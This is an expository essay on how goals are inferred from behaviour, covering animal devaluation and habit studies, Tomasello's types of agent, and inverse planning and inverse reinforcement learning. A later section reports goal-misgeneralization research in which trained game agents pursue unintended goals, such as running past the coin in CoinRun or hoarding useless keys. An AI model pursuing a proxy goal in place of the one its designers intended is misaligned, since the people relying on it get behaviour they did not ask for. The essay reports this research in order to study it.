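Planning is flexible but takes time and computation, while looking up a stored value is quick. An animal might therefore plan while a task is new and rely on stored values once the task has become predictable. A controller can also store a prediction of which situations it will soon be in, called a *successor representation*, and keep the value of each situation separate. In the rat's case, it stores the prediction that pressing leads to a pellet with probability 0.8. When the pellet's value drops to 0, the controller multiplies 0.8 by 0 and stops pressing, as the planner does.

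The successor representation differs from full planning when the route changes. Suppose pressing the lever opens a door to a passage that leads to pellets. If the rat is put in the passage and finds that it now leads nowhere, a planner can combine "pressing opens the passage" with "the passage is empty" and stop pressing. The stored prediction that pressing leads to a pellet stays at 0.8 until the controller relearns it. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Navigation through the complex world* that a successor representation adjusts quickly in simple devaluation tests but slowly when the consequences of actions change.

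### Are there two systems?

Brain experiments support the idea that rats have separate systems for planning and habit. Mugan and colleagues report that rats' actions remain sensitive to devaluation when experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. This suggests that the region contributes to habits and that another part of the brain can guide the same action by its outcome.

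The behaviour alone is harder to interpret because, as De Wit and colleagues note, someone who keeps working for a devalued outcome may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Several studies have compared people's performance on devaluation tests with a task that estimates how much they rely on model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. If habits worked through the stored values used in model-free learning, one would expect people who relied more on it to adjust worse.

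*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* objects more broadly that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work and interact. Some psychologists describe the automatic system as a set of links between cues and responses, while in reinforcement learning it contains values for actions. Unlike a value, a link can trigger a response without representing whether the response is worth making. In *Associations do not energize behavior*, Eder and Dignath (2021) defend the psychologist Kurt Lewin's argument, then a hundred years old, that an association between a stimulus and a response doesn't by itself motivate anyone to act.

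Planning and habit can also work together in a single action. Mugan and colleagues describe theories in which an agent plans which subgoals to pursue, then carries out a stored sequence of actions to reach each one. Someone travelling to a conference may think carefully about whether to fly or drive, then tie her shoelaces without thinking. Whether her behaviour counts as planned or habitual depends on which part one considers.

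### Habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported the first evidence that long training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. They then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing keys for that snack.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and failed each time.

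| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Amount of training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | To avoid electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 1B | 72 | To avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Coins worth points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
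| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the one that kept its value. In Experiment 1A, they cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected shock by an average of 74%, but their responses to the other signal by only 2%. Longer training didn't reliably weaken this difference. Its effect came closest to significance in Experiment 1B (*p* = 0.062), but the people with the most training there were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least.

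In experiments 2, 3A and 3B, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference to sensitivity as if it did. This is moderate evidence against an effect, and the evidence from the avoidance experiments was weaker. Experiments 3A and 3B closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, with two main differences. Tricomi and colleagues tested people in a noisy brain scanner, which may have stressed them. They also told people only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack. Their one-day group heard this on the day of the test, but their three-day group had heard it two days earlier, so the three-day group's apparent habit may have been partly due to forgetting the instruction.

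De Wit and colleagues didn't conclude that people lack habits. Three days may be too short to form one, since people in one diary study took between 18 and 254 days to form a new habit, and 66 on average. Healthy people may also form habits in the laboratory but override them when they concentrate on the task. Outside the laboratory, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

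In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) moved the training into everyday life. Participants could open a phone app at any time to search for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit had a small cost. The app told one group on the third day, and two other groups on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. Gera and colleagues' statistical model implies that visits dropped to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, but only to about 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training.

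This is better evidence that long training can produce habits in people, but the effect was not consistent across measures. On an index of how much each participant adapted, the average was almost the same after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45). The results after long training fitted a mixture of two groups, one that adapted and one that didn't, so long training may create habits in some people but not others.

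*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a way to produce inflexible responses in one session of about an hour. Its first experiment excluded about half the participants, and a revised version excluded about 30%. Nobody has yet checked whether the results predict people's habits in daily life.

### What the devaluation test leaves open

If a rat stops pressing after devaluation, its pressing depended on the food's value. But the rat may only have chosen between pressing and not pressing, without comparing several ways to get food. Even Rescorla's rats, which could press a lever or pull a chain, could have chosen correctly by keeping track of which food each action produced. They didn't have to devise a plan with several steps or commit to one. A rat using a successor representation could also have changed its behavior without simulating any future course of action.

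An animal that keeps pressing may still have a goal. The rat may not have tasted the food since its illness, or it may be carrying out a chain of actions that it began for a good reason. Similarly, someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday but drives to the office out of habit has a goal but is using the wrong means to reach it.

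## Tomasello's types of agent

Tomasello describes four types of agent, which he thinks evolved one after another and which appear in roughly the same order as children grow up. He distinguishes *goal-directed agents*, which only act and adjust, from *intentional agents*, which also consider possible actions before acting and choose among them. A rat may stop pressing a lever once the food has lost its value without ever having compared two ways of getting food.

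### How the account developed

Tomasello already used the term "intentional agent" in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999) for an animate being that has goals, chooses among behavioural means of reaching them, and chooses what to pay attention to. But the book was mainly about how children come to see *other people* in this way, at about nine months. At the time he thought only humans saw others as intentional agents. Experiments later persuaded him that chimpanzees also understand something about others' goals, and by 2005 he and his colleagues had come to think that forming goals together sets humans apart.

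Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) describe the next version of Tomasello's theory, in which infants begin to engage in joint attention with adults in a "9-month revolution". At age three, children begin to think as members of a group and to protest when somebody breaks a shared commitment. All these versions concern what children understand about other people or do with them. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello started instead from how a creature controls its own behaviour, and he applied the same idea to children in *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024). Under this later approach, a squirrel can count as an intentional agent whether or not it understands that other squirrels are intentional agents.

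Reflexes work well when the same stimulus reliably calls for the same response, as with breathing and swallowing. But evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, as Tomasello (2025) argues in *Agency and Intentionality*. Some organisms have therefore evolved as feedback systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation, and check whether their actions are working. Tomasello's types of agent differ in how they regulate this process.

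### What each type adds to the loop

In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, Tomasello (2024) describes the first three types as control systems with one, two and three levels. Humans then added ways to run such a system with one another.

| Type | What it adds | Ancestors | Living example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | A goal, attention and action, with a decision whether to act | First vertebrates | Lizards |
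| Intentional | An executive level that imagines possible actions and chooses one | First mammals | Squirrels |
| Rational | A second level that monitors the choosing itself | First great apes | Chimpanzees |
| Socially normative | Goals and standards that partners or a group share | Early humans | Humans |

Tomasello doesn't count some animals as agents, such as the tiny worm *C. elegans*. As emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* summarises his book, the worm moves and food either goes into its mouth or doesn't. A lizard can't feed this way because it eats insects, which move unpredictably. It has to leave its hiding place, go where the insects are and pick one out. Tomasello thinks it does this through a series of "go/no-go" decisions, each about whether to take the opportunity in front of it. It can stop everything it is doing by freezing, but it can't hold back one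 action in favour of another.

A mammal can choose between actions before it acts, because its executive level represents several actions with their likely results. To choose one, it has to suppress the others. Part of the evidence comes from rats that stop at a choice point and look back and forth, which the psychologist Edward Tolman called "vicarious trial and error". According to *Evolution of Agency*, a set of chapter notes on the 2022 book, Tomasello thinks that these rats are comparing two imagined actions. The hesitation fits his interpretation, but a rat might also hesitate because two things attract it about equally.

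Other experiments offer animals a small reward that is easy to get and a larger one that is harder. Dolphins, rats and many primates go for the large reward when their chances are good and often settle for the small one when they aren't. Tomasello takes this to mean that the animals are comparing their options. A controller with stored values could behave similarly if it had learned the reward each choice usually brings at each level of difficulty, so these experiments are most persuasive when the situation is new to the animal.

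Great apes can also reconsider a decision. O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) let apes see where the best food was and choose that place, but didn't give them the food. They then gave the apes information suggesting that the best food was somewhere else. Many looked at the first place again. Tomasello argues that they were checking the belief behind a decision they had already made, though he adds the caveat "If this is indeed what they were doing". By contrast, an animal that settles for an easy reward needs only a feeling that the harder action may fail.

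Tomasello also uses "rational" to cover an understanding of causes. The chapter notes describe chimpanzees that saw one end of a balance beam go down and inferred that the cup on that end held a banana.

In the fourth type, two or more people form a goal together, and each can hold the others to their parts. It therefore differs from the ape's type by more than an added level. Tomasello links agency shared by two partners to *Homo heidelbergensis*, an early human species, and agency shared by a whole cultural group to *Homo sapiens*.

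### Food behind a glass screen

If Tomasello is right, a lizard that sees food behind a glass screen with a gap at one end goes straight for the food and hits the glass. It perceives that it still has no food, so it tries again or gives up. If its movements happen to bring it to the gap, it sees a new opportunity and takes it. It may well get the food this way, but without ever comparing the longer route with the direct one.

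A squirrel can stop in front of the glass screen, imagine both routes, resist the direct one and go round. A chimpanzee can do all this and also doubt its plan. If it has decided to go round the left end and then hears something that suggests the gap is on the right, it can check before it sets off. Two people can agree that one will hold the screen aside while the other takes the food. If the second person eats all of it, the first will protest that this wasn't what they agreed.

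James's test, whether an animal reaches a fixed end by varying means, doesn't distinguish the lizard from the squirrel. The frog under his jar got out by trying one thing after another, which by Tomasello's standard only requires it to be a goal-directed agent. To find out whether an animal chose its route in advance, an experimenter has to look at its first move. A correct first move is good evidence of this only if the animal hasn't already learned to go round glass.

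### The same types in children

Tomasello thinks that infants are goal-directed agents for about their first nine months, become intentional agents at 9 to 12 months, and can monitor their own thinking from age 3 or 4. These abilities develop in the order they evolved, except that infants start sharing goals with adults at about the age they become intentional agents, long before they can reflect on their decisions. In evolution, shared agency came after the reflective agency of apes.

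Tomasello's main evidence for the change at 9 to 12 months is that younger infants fail simple tasks. If an experimenter hides a toy under the only cloth on the table, eight-month-olds quickly lift the cloth and take the toy. But if there are two cloths and they have already found the toy under cloth A, they often search there again, even after watching the experimenter put it under cloth B. This "A-not-B error" lasts until about 11 months. Until the same age, infants who see a toy behind a transparent barrier tend to reach straight for it and hit the glass, even after several failures.

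Tomasello argues that one cloth requires only a decision about whether to lift it, while two cloths require a choice between them. The rival explanation is that infants know about both options but can't suppress the more tempting one. He grants that this is partly right, but replies that choosing an option always involves inhibiting the alternatives. That makes his own explanation harder to test, because when an infant's hand hits the glass, we can't tell whether she failed to think of the detour or thought of it but couldn't stop herself from reaching straight ahead.

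Six-month-olds sometimes appear to choose. Hamlin and colleagues (2007) showed them two stuffed animals, one of which had behaved more nicely, and the infants tended to touch the nicer one. Tomasello suggests that they had become attracted to it while watching it behave and reached for it as soon as they saw it again, without comparing the two.

The evidence for comparison is stronger in older children. Herrmann and colleagues (2015) showed three-year-olds a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away, and made clear that going for one meant losing the other, so the children had to compare them before choosing. They did about as well as chimpanzees but not as well as six-year-olds. Three-year-olds can therefore make such choices, but the study can't establish that the ability appears at nine months.

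O'Madagain and colleagues also gave children the double-checking task. Five-year-olds checked their first choice after receiving new information, as many of the apes had, but three-year-olds didn't. In a second version, another child came in and chose a different place. This time even three-year-olds checked, but apes didn't when another ape disagreed with them. Tomasello infers that young children learn to examine their own beliefs largely by encountering other people's beliefs.

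### Infants' own means

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched his own children for the first signs that they were using means to reach ends. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, he described holding his hand or a cushion between his son Laurent and something the boy wanted. For months Laurent failed to get past the obstacle. At about seven and a half months he began to hit it out of the way and then grasp the object. He had hit things before, but now he did it to reach something else. In 1999, Tomasello treated this kind of behaviour as a sign that infants had begun to separate their goals from their means.

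Peter Willatts disagreed with Piaget's view that infants of this age still didn't understand supports, such as a cloth with a toy on it. In *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984), he let infants choose between a support that would bring them a new object and one that would bring them a familiar object. Nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring the new object, but six-month-olds chose at random. The nine-month-olds could also remove a barrier and then use the support behind it to get an object, and they ignored the support when the object wasn't on it.

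That last condition matters because babies like pulling cloths. An infant who pulls whether or not there is a toy on the cloth may just enjoy pulling, as Nora enjoyed cutting, but one who pulls only when it will bring the toy is using the cloth as a means.

The age at which infants succeed depends on the task and on practice. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) report that seven-month-olds can learn with training to pull a cloth to bring a hidden toy within reach, and that Willatts found eight-month-olds doing it spontaneously. *Means-end problem solving in infancy* (2019) followed 23 infants from 6 to 24 months. At 6.9 months they began to pull a towel intentionally to get an object, but they did not begin to rotate a turntable for the same purpose until 10.8 months. Poor control of the hands may explain some failures at younger ages. *Inability of Five-Month-Old Infants to Retrieve a Contiguous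 Object* proposes that five-month-olds fail to pick up one object from the top of another because they accidentally touch the edge of the lower one while reaching for the upper one.

These experiments fit Tomasello's earlier account better than his later one. Pulling a cloth to get a toy separates a means from a goal. But if lifting a single cloth requires only a go/no-go decision, pulling one may too, so an eight-month-old who does it might still be only a goal-directed agent by his later standard. The infants in Willatts's experiment, who chose between two supports, come closer to meeting that standard, and nine months is the right age. But Tomasello's explanation of the six-month-olds and the stuffed animals might apply here too, since the infants may have gone for the new object without comparing it with the old one.

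### From one's own means to other people's

Tomasello had already proposed in his 1999 book that children understand other people's intentions through their own. An infant who knocks a cushion aside to get a toy has some experience of keeping a goal while changing what she does. She also sees other people as like herself, so once she separates goals from means in her own actions, she can interpret theirs in the same way. This would explain why infants start following adults' attention and copying their actions soon afterwards.

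Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, used a single task to study both how infants reach a goal and how they understand someone else doing so. Twelve-month-olds who watched a person pull a cloth to get a toy understood that her goal was the toy. Ten-month-olds who were better at getting toys this way themselves were more likely to understand it. Tomasello's claim predicts this, although more advanced infants might do better at both for some other reason.

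Infants can understand simpler goals without this experience. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) tested three-month-olds who couldn't yet reach for things. Some saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw her reach for the same place whatever was there. The infants learned to expect her to keep reaching for that object or place, but they didn't learn to expect this when her movements were passive. Practice with sticky mittens may help three-month-olds, but they don't need it to see a reach as having a goal. Tomasello could still be right that infants need their own experience to understand means.

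### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

A lizard that adjusts its pursuit until it catches an insect is goal-directed in Tomasello's sense. It might still fail a devaluation test by chasing that kind of insect just as eagerly after learning that eating it causes illness. A rat that passes such a test counts as goal-directed in learning psychology, but passing isn't enough to make it an intentional agent in Tomasello's sense.

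| What the animal does | In learning psychology | In Tomasello's typology |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its pursuit until it succeeds | Undecided without further tests | At least a goal-directed agent |
| Stops working for food that has lost its value | Goal-directed action | At least a goal-directed agent |
| Imagines several actions and chooses one | Planning, which should also pass devaluation | Intentional agent |
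| Keeps working for food it no longer wants | Probably a habit | Undecided, because a single action doesn't fix the type |

The last row reflects the fact that learning psychologists classify actions, whereas Tomasello classifies creatures by the most complex control they are capable of. The same rat may press a lever from habit today and to get food tomorrow, and learning psychologists would classify the two presses differently. For Tomasello, a person who drives to the office on a Saturday by mistake is still an intentional agent. *Agency* (2024) connects the two ideas by describing action as a set of nested control loops, in which higher loops set the goals of lower ones. When an action becomes habitual, control of it passes to a lower loop that runs automatically.

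### Does a set point amount to a goal?

Tomasello's simplest agent, such as a lizard, is a feedback loop. A thermostat is also a feedback loop, so Tomasello has to either explain what a lizard has that a thermostat lacks or accept that the thermostat's setting is a goal. If the setting is a goal, then the mechanisms that keep a person's body temperature steady have goals too.

Some theorists find goals almost everywhere. *Mind Everywhere* adopts James's idea of reaching the same goal by different means and allows that even a cell can be an agent. The lower forms of intelligence it describes require only persistence and plasticity. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses the same two features, which come from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A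 beetle that steers by polarized light can have both without intending anything.

According to the chapter notes, Tomasello describes a goal as a situation that an organism imagines in perceptual form and is motivated to bring about. He thinks living agents differ from present machines chiefly in how flexibly they attend to opportunities and obstacles, and he has since proposed, in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), that work on artificial intelligence could learn from how biological agents evolved. Such flexibility separates a lizard from a thermostat, which registers only temperature, but it separates a lizard less clearly from a self-driving car, which Tomasello himself gives as an example of a control system. He also can't deny the thermostat a goal on the grounds that somebody else set its dial, because he holds that nature ultimately built in the goals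 of living agents. It seems reasonable to grant the thermostat a goal in the thin sense of a state set inside it, and to look for the important differences in how an agent chooses its means.

*Biological agency* argues that biologists don't need the concept of agency, because complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. It criticises people who claim that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain agency. Tomasello doesn't claim this, and his agents are feedback mechanisms that natural selection produced. His typology is useful if it predicts something that a general appeal to feedback doesn't. One such prediction is that a creature without an executive level should fail whenever it has to suppress an attractive action in favour of a better one.

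### A ladder of species

Tomasello's series runs from worms through lizards, squirrels and apes to humans. In *Up the Staircase of Agency*, a review of the 2022 book, Kozintsev (2024) compares the series to the old *scala naturae*, a ladder of creatures leading up to God, except that Tomasello's leads up to humans. But evolution branches, and modern lizards have been evolving for as long as modern humans have.

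Kozintsev nevertheless defends the series in part. The branches left the human line one after another, and if a branch has changed little, its living members can stand in for the ancestors. Chimpanzees and humans have both had six million years to change, but chimpanzees have changed so much less that the primatologist Richard Wrangham placed the common ancestor in their genus. In *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, Moll questions an earlier book by Tomasello for using chimpanzees this way. The defence is weakest for behaviour, because an animal whose body has changed little may have acquired new ways of making decisions.

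Moll also objects that Tomasello wavers in the earlier book between two pictures of the human mind. In the first, humans have an ape's mind with a new capacity added. In the second, that capacity changes the whole mind, so that even the abilities humans seem to share with apes work differently. The later typology is closer to the first picture, since each new form builds on the ones before it. But Tomasello also thinks that children's ability to take several views of the same thing develops from their interactions with other people, which is closer to the second.

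The transitions between the types may look more abrupt than they were because the examples are so far apart. Kozintsev asks about fish, amphibians, lemurs and monkeys, and reports that Tomasello admits he has no answers yet. An animal from one of these groups might compare two actions in some situations but not in others, which would make it harder to separate goal-directed agents from intentional ones. The appearance of language is the only break that Kozintsev considers beyond doubt.

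Other critics think the typology ranks some animals too low. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, accept that agency has levels but attribute it to all living things. They see no reason for it to begin with reptiles, and point to fish and invertebrates. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* cites snakes that seek company, prefer larger groups and associate with particular individuals. It accepts that the snakes might do this as merely goal-directed agents, but objects to the habit of preferring the most minimal explanation of social behaviour. The snakes' preferences are good evidence that they have social goals, but not yet that they compare different ways of reaching them.

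Tomasello's table of types traces only the line that led to humans, so birds and insects are less of a problem for his account than they seem. Kozintsev reports that Tomasello allows for parallel evolution in other lines. Ants and bees show the beginnings of agency, and some birds, especially social ones, have evolved the kind of conscious control that he ascribes to mammals. A crow that planned a detour would therefore fit his account, but a lizard that planned one when it first saw the glass would be harder to explain. Either the executive level would be older than mammals, or lizards would have evolved it separately and would be a poor guide to the first vertebrates.

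## Inferring a goal from behaviour

A crow that walks round a glass screen may want the food behind it or may want to get away from the experimenter. An observer can't see which, and has to infer the goal from the bird's behaviour.

People constantly infer goals from behaviour, and often several goals fit what they see. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to where she was already going, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be on her way to do something else.

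### Planning in reverse

Baker and colleagues treated this kind of inference as planning run backwards. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer who knows how a sensible agent would pursue each possible goal can start with the actions and compare the goals, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) × *P*(goal | environment)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal given the actions the observer has seen. The first term on the right, the *likelihood*, is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The second term, the *prior*, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw the actions. The observer multiplies the two terms for each goal, then scales the results to add up to 1, which is what ∝ means here.

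To get the likelihoods, Baker and colleagues assumed that agents plan fairly well but make mistakes. Every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent picks each move with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the move's value. If one of two moves reduces the total penalty by one unit, an agent with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time, and an agent with a β of 0 picks at random. Without this allowance for mistakes, an observer would have to rule out a goal as soon as the agent took one wrong step.

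Suppose Anna gets up from her desk, and an observer thinks it equally likely that she wants the key on a hook or a book on a shelf. The probability that she steps toward the hook is 0.8 if she wants the key and 0.3 if she wants the book. After one such step, the calculation gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the key and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the book, so the probability that she wants the key is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. Each further step toward the hook multiplies the odds in favour of the key by 8/3, so after three steps they are about 19 to 1.

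She may want the key because she collects old keys, or because she wants to open the door on the other side of the room. She would take the same route to the hook for either goal, so each step has a likelihood of 0.8 under both, and the odds between them don't start to change until she has the key. If a step toward the door then has a likelihood of 0.8 for someone who wants the door open and 0.3 for a collector, the first such step changes the odds as much as her first step toward the hook did.

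| What the observer has seen | Probability that she wants the key and not the book | Probability that she wants the door open and not just the key |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step toward the hook | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Two steps toward the hook | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Three steps toward the hook | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| She takes the key, then one step toward the door | Settled | 0.73 |

In real life, most people would guess from the start that she wanted the door open, because few people collect keys. Their confidence comes entirely from the prior, which reflects what they know about people in general. They know much less about lizards or computer programs.

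Baker and colleagues tested whether people's inferences follow the formula. They showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. A and B lay in the upper and lower right corners, behind a wall. While the dot was going round the wall, people rated A and B about equally likely, because the dot was on the shortest path to both. Once the dot had passed the wall and stepped toward one of them, people were no longer uncertain.

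When the wall had a gap in it, people judged B less likely to be the dot's goal as soon as the dot started to go round the wall, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The means an agent passes up can therefore be evidence about its goal. Even infants seem to expect agents to take efficient routes.

The three explanations of the woman in the street correspond to three models that Baker and colleagues compared: a single goal pursued with mistakes, a goal that can change, and a final goal with subgoals on the way. The model with changing goals matched people's ratings best in this experiment. Only the subgoal model deals with means, and it has the same difficulty as Anna's observer. It can explain a detour as a trip to a subgoal, but the agent makes no detour if the key hangs on the direct route to the door.

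### Rewards that fit anything

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make machines learn what people want by watching them. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the machine searches for the behaviour that gives the highest total reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the machine is given the behaviour and has to infer the reward function.

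They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best one. As Amin and Singh (2016) restate the result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>*a*</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward in each state. *P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>*a*</sub> are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under the action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* adds up the future reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore holds when, in every state, following the policy does at least as well as taking action *a* once and then returning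 to the policy.

If the reward is zero everywhere, future reward is zero from every state, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for any policy. A constant reward has the same effect. If every state gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, future reward is 10 from every state, so no action is better than any other. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to avoid walking to the hook, so Anna's walk is consistent with indifference.

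The formula from Baker and colleagues doesn't have quite this problem, because it accounts for how probable the behaviour is under each goal. If Anna were indifferent and equally likely to step in any of four directions, the probability of three steps in a row toward the hook would be 1/64. If she wanted the key, it would be about 1/2, so indifference is a possible but much worse explanation of her walk.

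Amin and Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. In the first, reward functions differ only in how they are written down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether a shop lists its prices in dollars or cents. In the second, more serious kind, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environment where the observer is watching but different behaviour elsewhere, as with the key and the door. The observer can reduce this second kind of ambiguity by watching the agent in other environments.

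### Changing the surroundings

In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also care, a little less, about a square *y* on the way. An observer cannot tell which is true from that maze alone, however long they watch. In a second maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that *y* is rewarding too. In a third, the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, so the observer can begin to compare how much the agent values the two.

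Amin and Singh then worked out how much this method could reveal about an agent's goal if the observer could rearrange the world at will. The observer first gives the agent direct choices between pairs of states. Each round can test many pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates, so seven rounds are enough to find the best of 100 states. A similar search finds the worst. To measure the value of any other state, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 0.7 chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

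An observer studying a real mouse can change only the maze's walls, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer with that limit. In mazes of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. Even the best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

Outcome devaluation and opening a child's box before she gets to it are both experiments that separate goals that normally lead to the same behaviour. But Amin and Singh's guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its rewards stay the same. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that agents built on language models meet such conditions. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that an observer can learn less about an agent's goals when the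 agent has mistaken beliefs about the world, as when a person who wants a key searches an empty drawer for it.

### Running past the coin

A designer who trains a program knows what the reward is, but the program may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

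"Get the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" had all earned the same reward in training, so moving the coin ruled out only the first as the agent's goal. To separate the other two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fitted "go right". But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so someone inferring the goal from those estimates would have chosen "go to the wall" instead.

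The remedy was to vary the coin's position during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This approach worked less well in a maze used by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese there. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

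A success rate can be misleading evidence of an agent's goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent also carried on past coins that it missed. It probably did slightly better than the baseline only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper reports that another agent, trained with a method called ACE, learned to go for the coin while practising on the new levels, although it received no reward there.

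Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that came to treat a means almost as an end. In a maze of keys and chests, it earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered chests by two to one in a later test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

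The agent in CoinRun may not have had the goal of going right, either. It may have just followed a rule that produces running and jumping. Langosco and colleagues proposed testing this by comparing how probable a path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a "device" following some fixed policy. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. They acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it doesn't settle what the CoinRun agent was doing.

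### Scoring a goal by its predictions

This comparison draws heavily on the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his terms, an observer who treats something as an agent with beliefs and goals takes the *intentional stance* toward it. He holds that this is justified if it helps to predict the thing's behaviour. An observer can already predict what a thermostat will do from its wiring, so it helps little to add that the thermostat wants the room at 25 degrees. But most people could hardly predict a chess opponent's moves without assuming that she wants to win.

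MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a goal, expressed as a utility function, and build a family of predictions from it. Each prediction assumes that the agent pursues the goal with a certain degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. They then measure how much better the best of these predictions does than a random guess. For a single decision among *n* actions, the score is

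max<sub>β</sub> *E*[log *P*<sub>β</sub>(action) − log(1/*n*)]

where *P*<sub>β</sub> is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the action the agent took, β again sets the competence, and *E* is the average over the agent's behaviour.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from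 the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give that score a minus sign.

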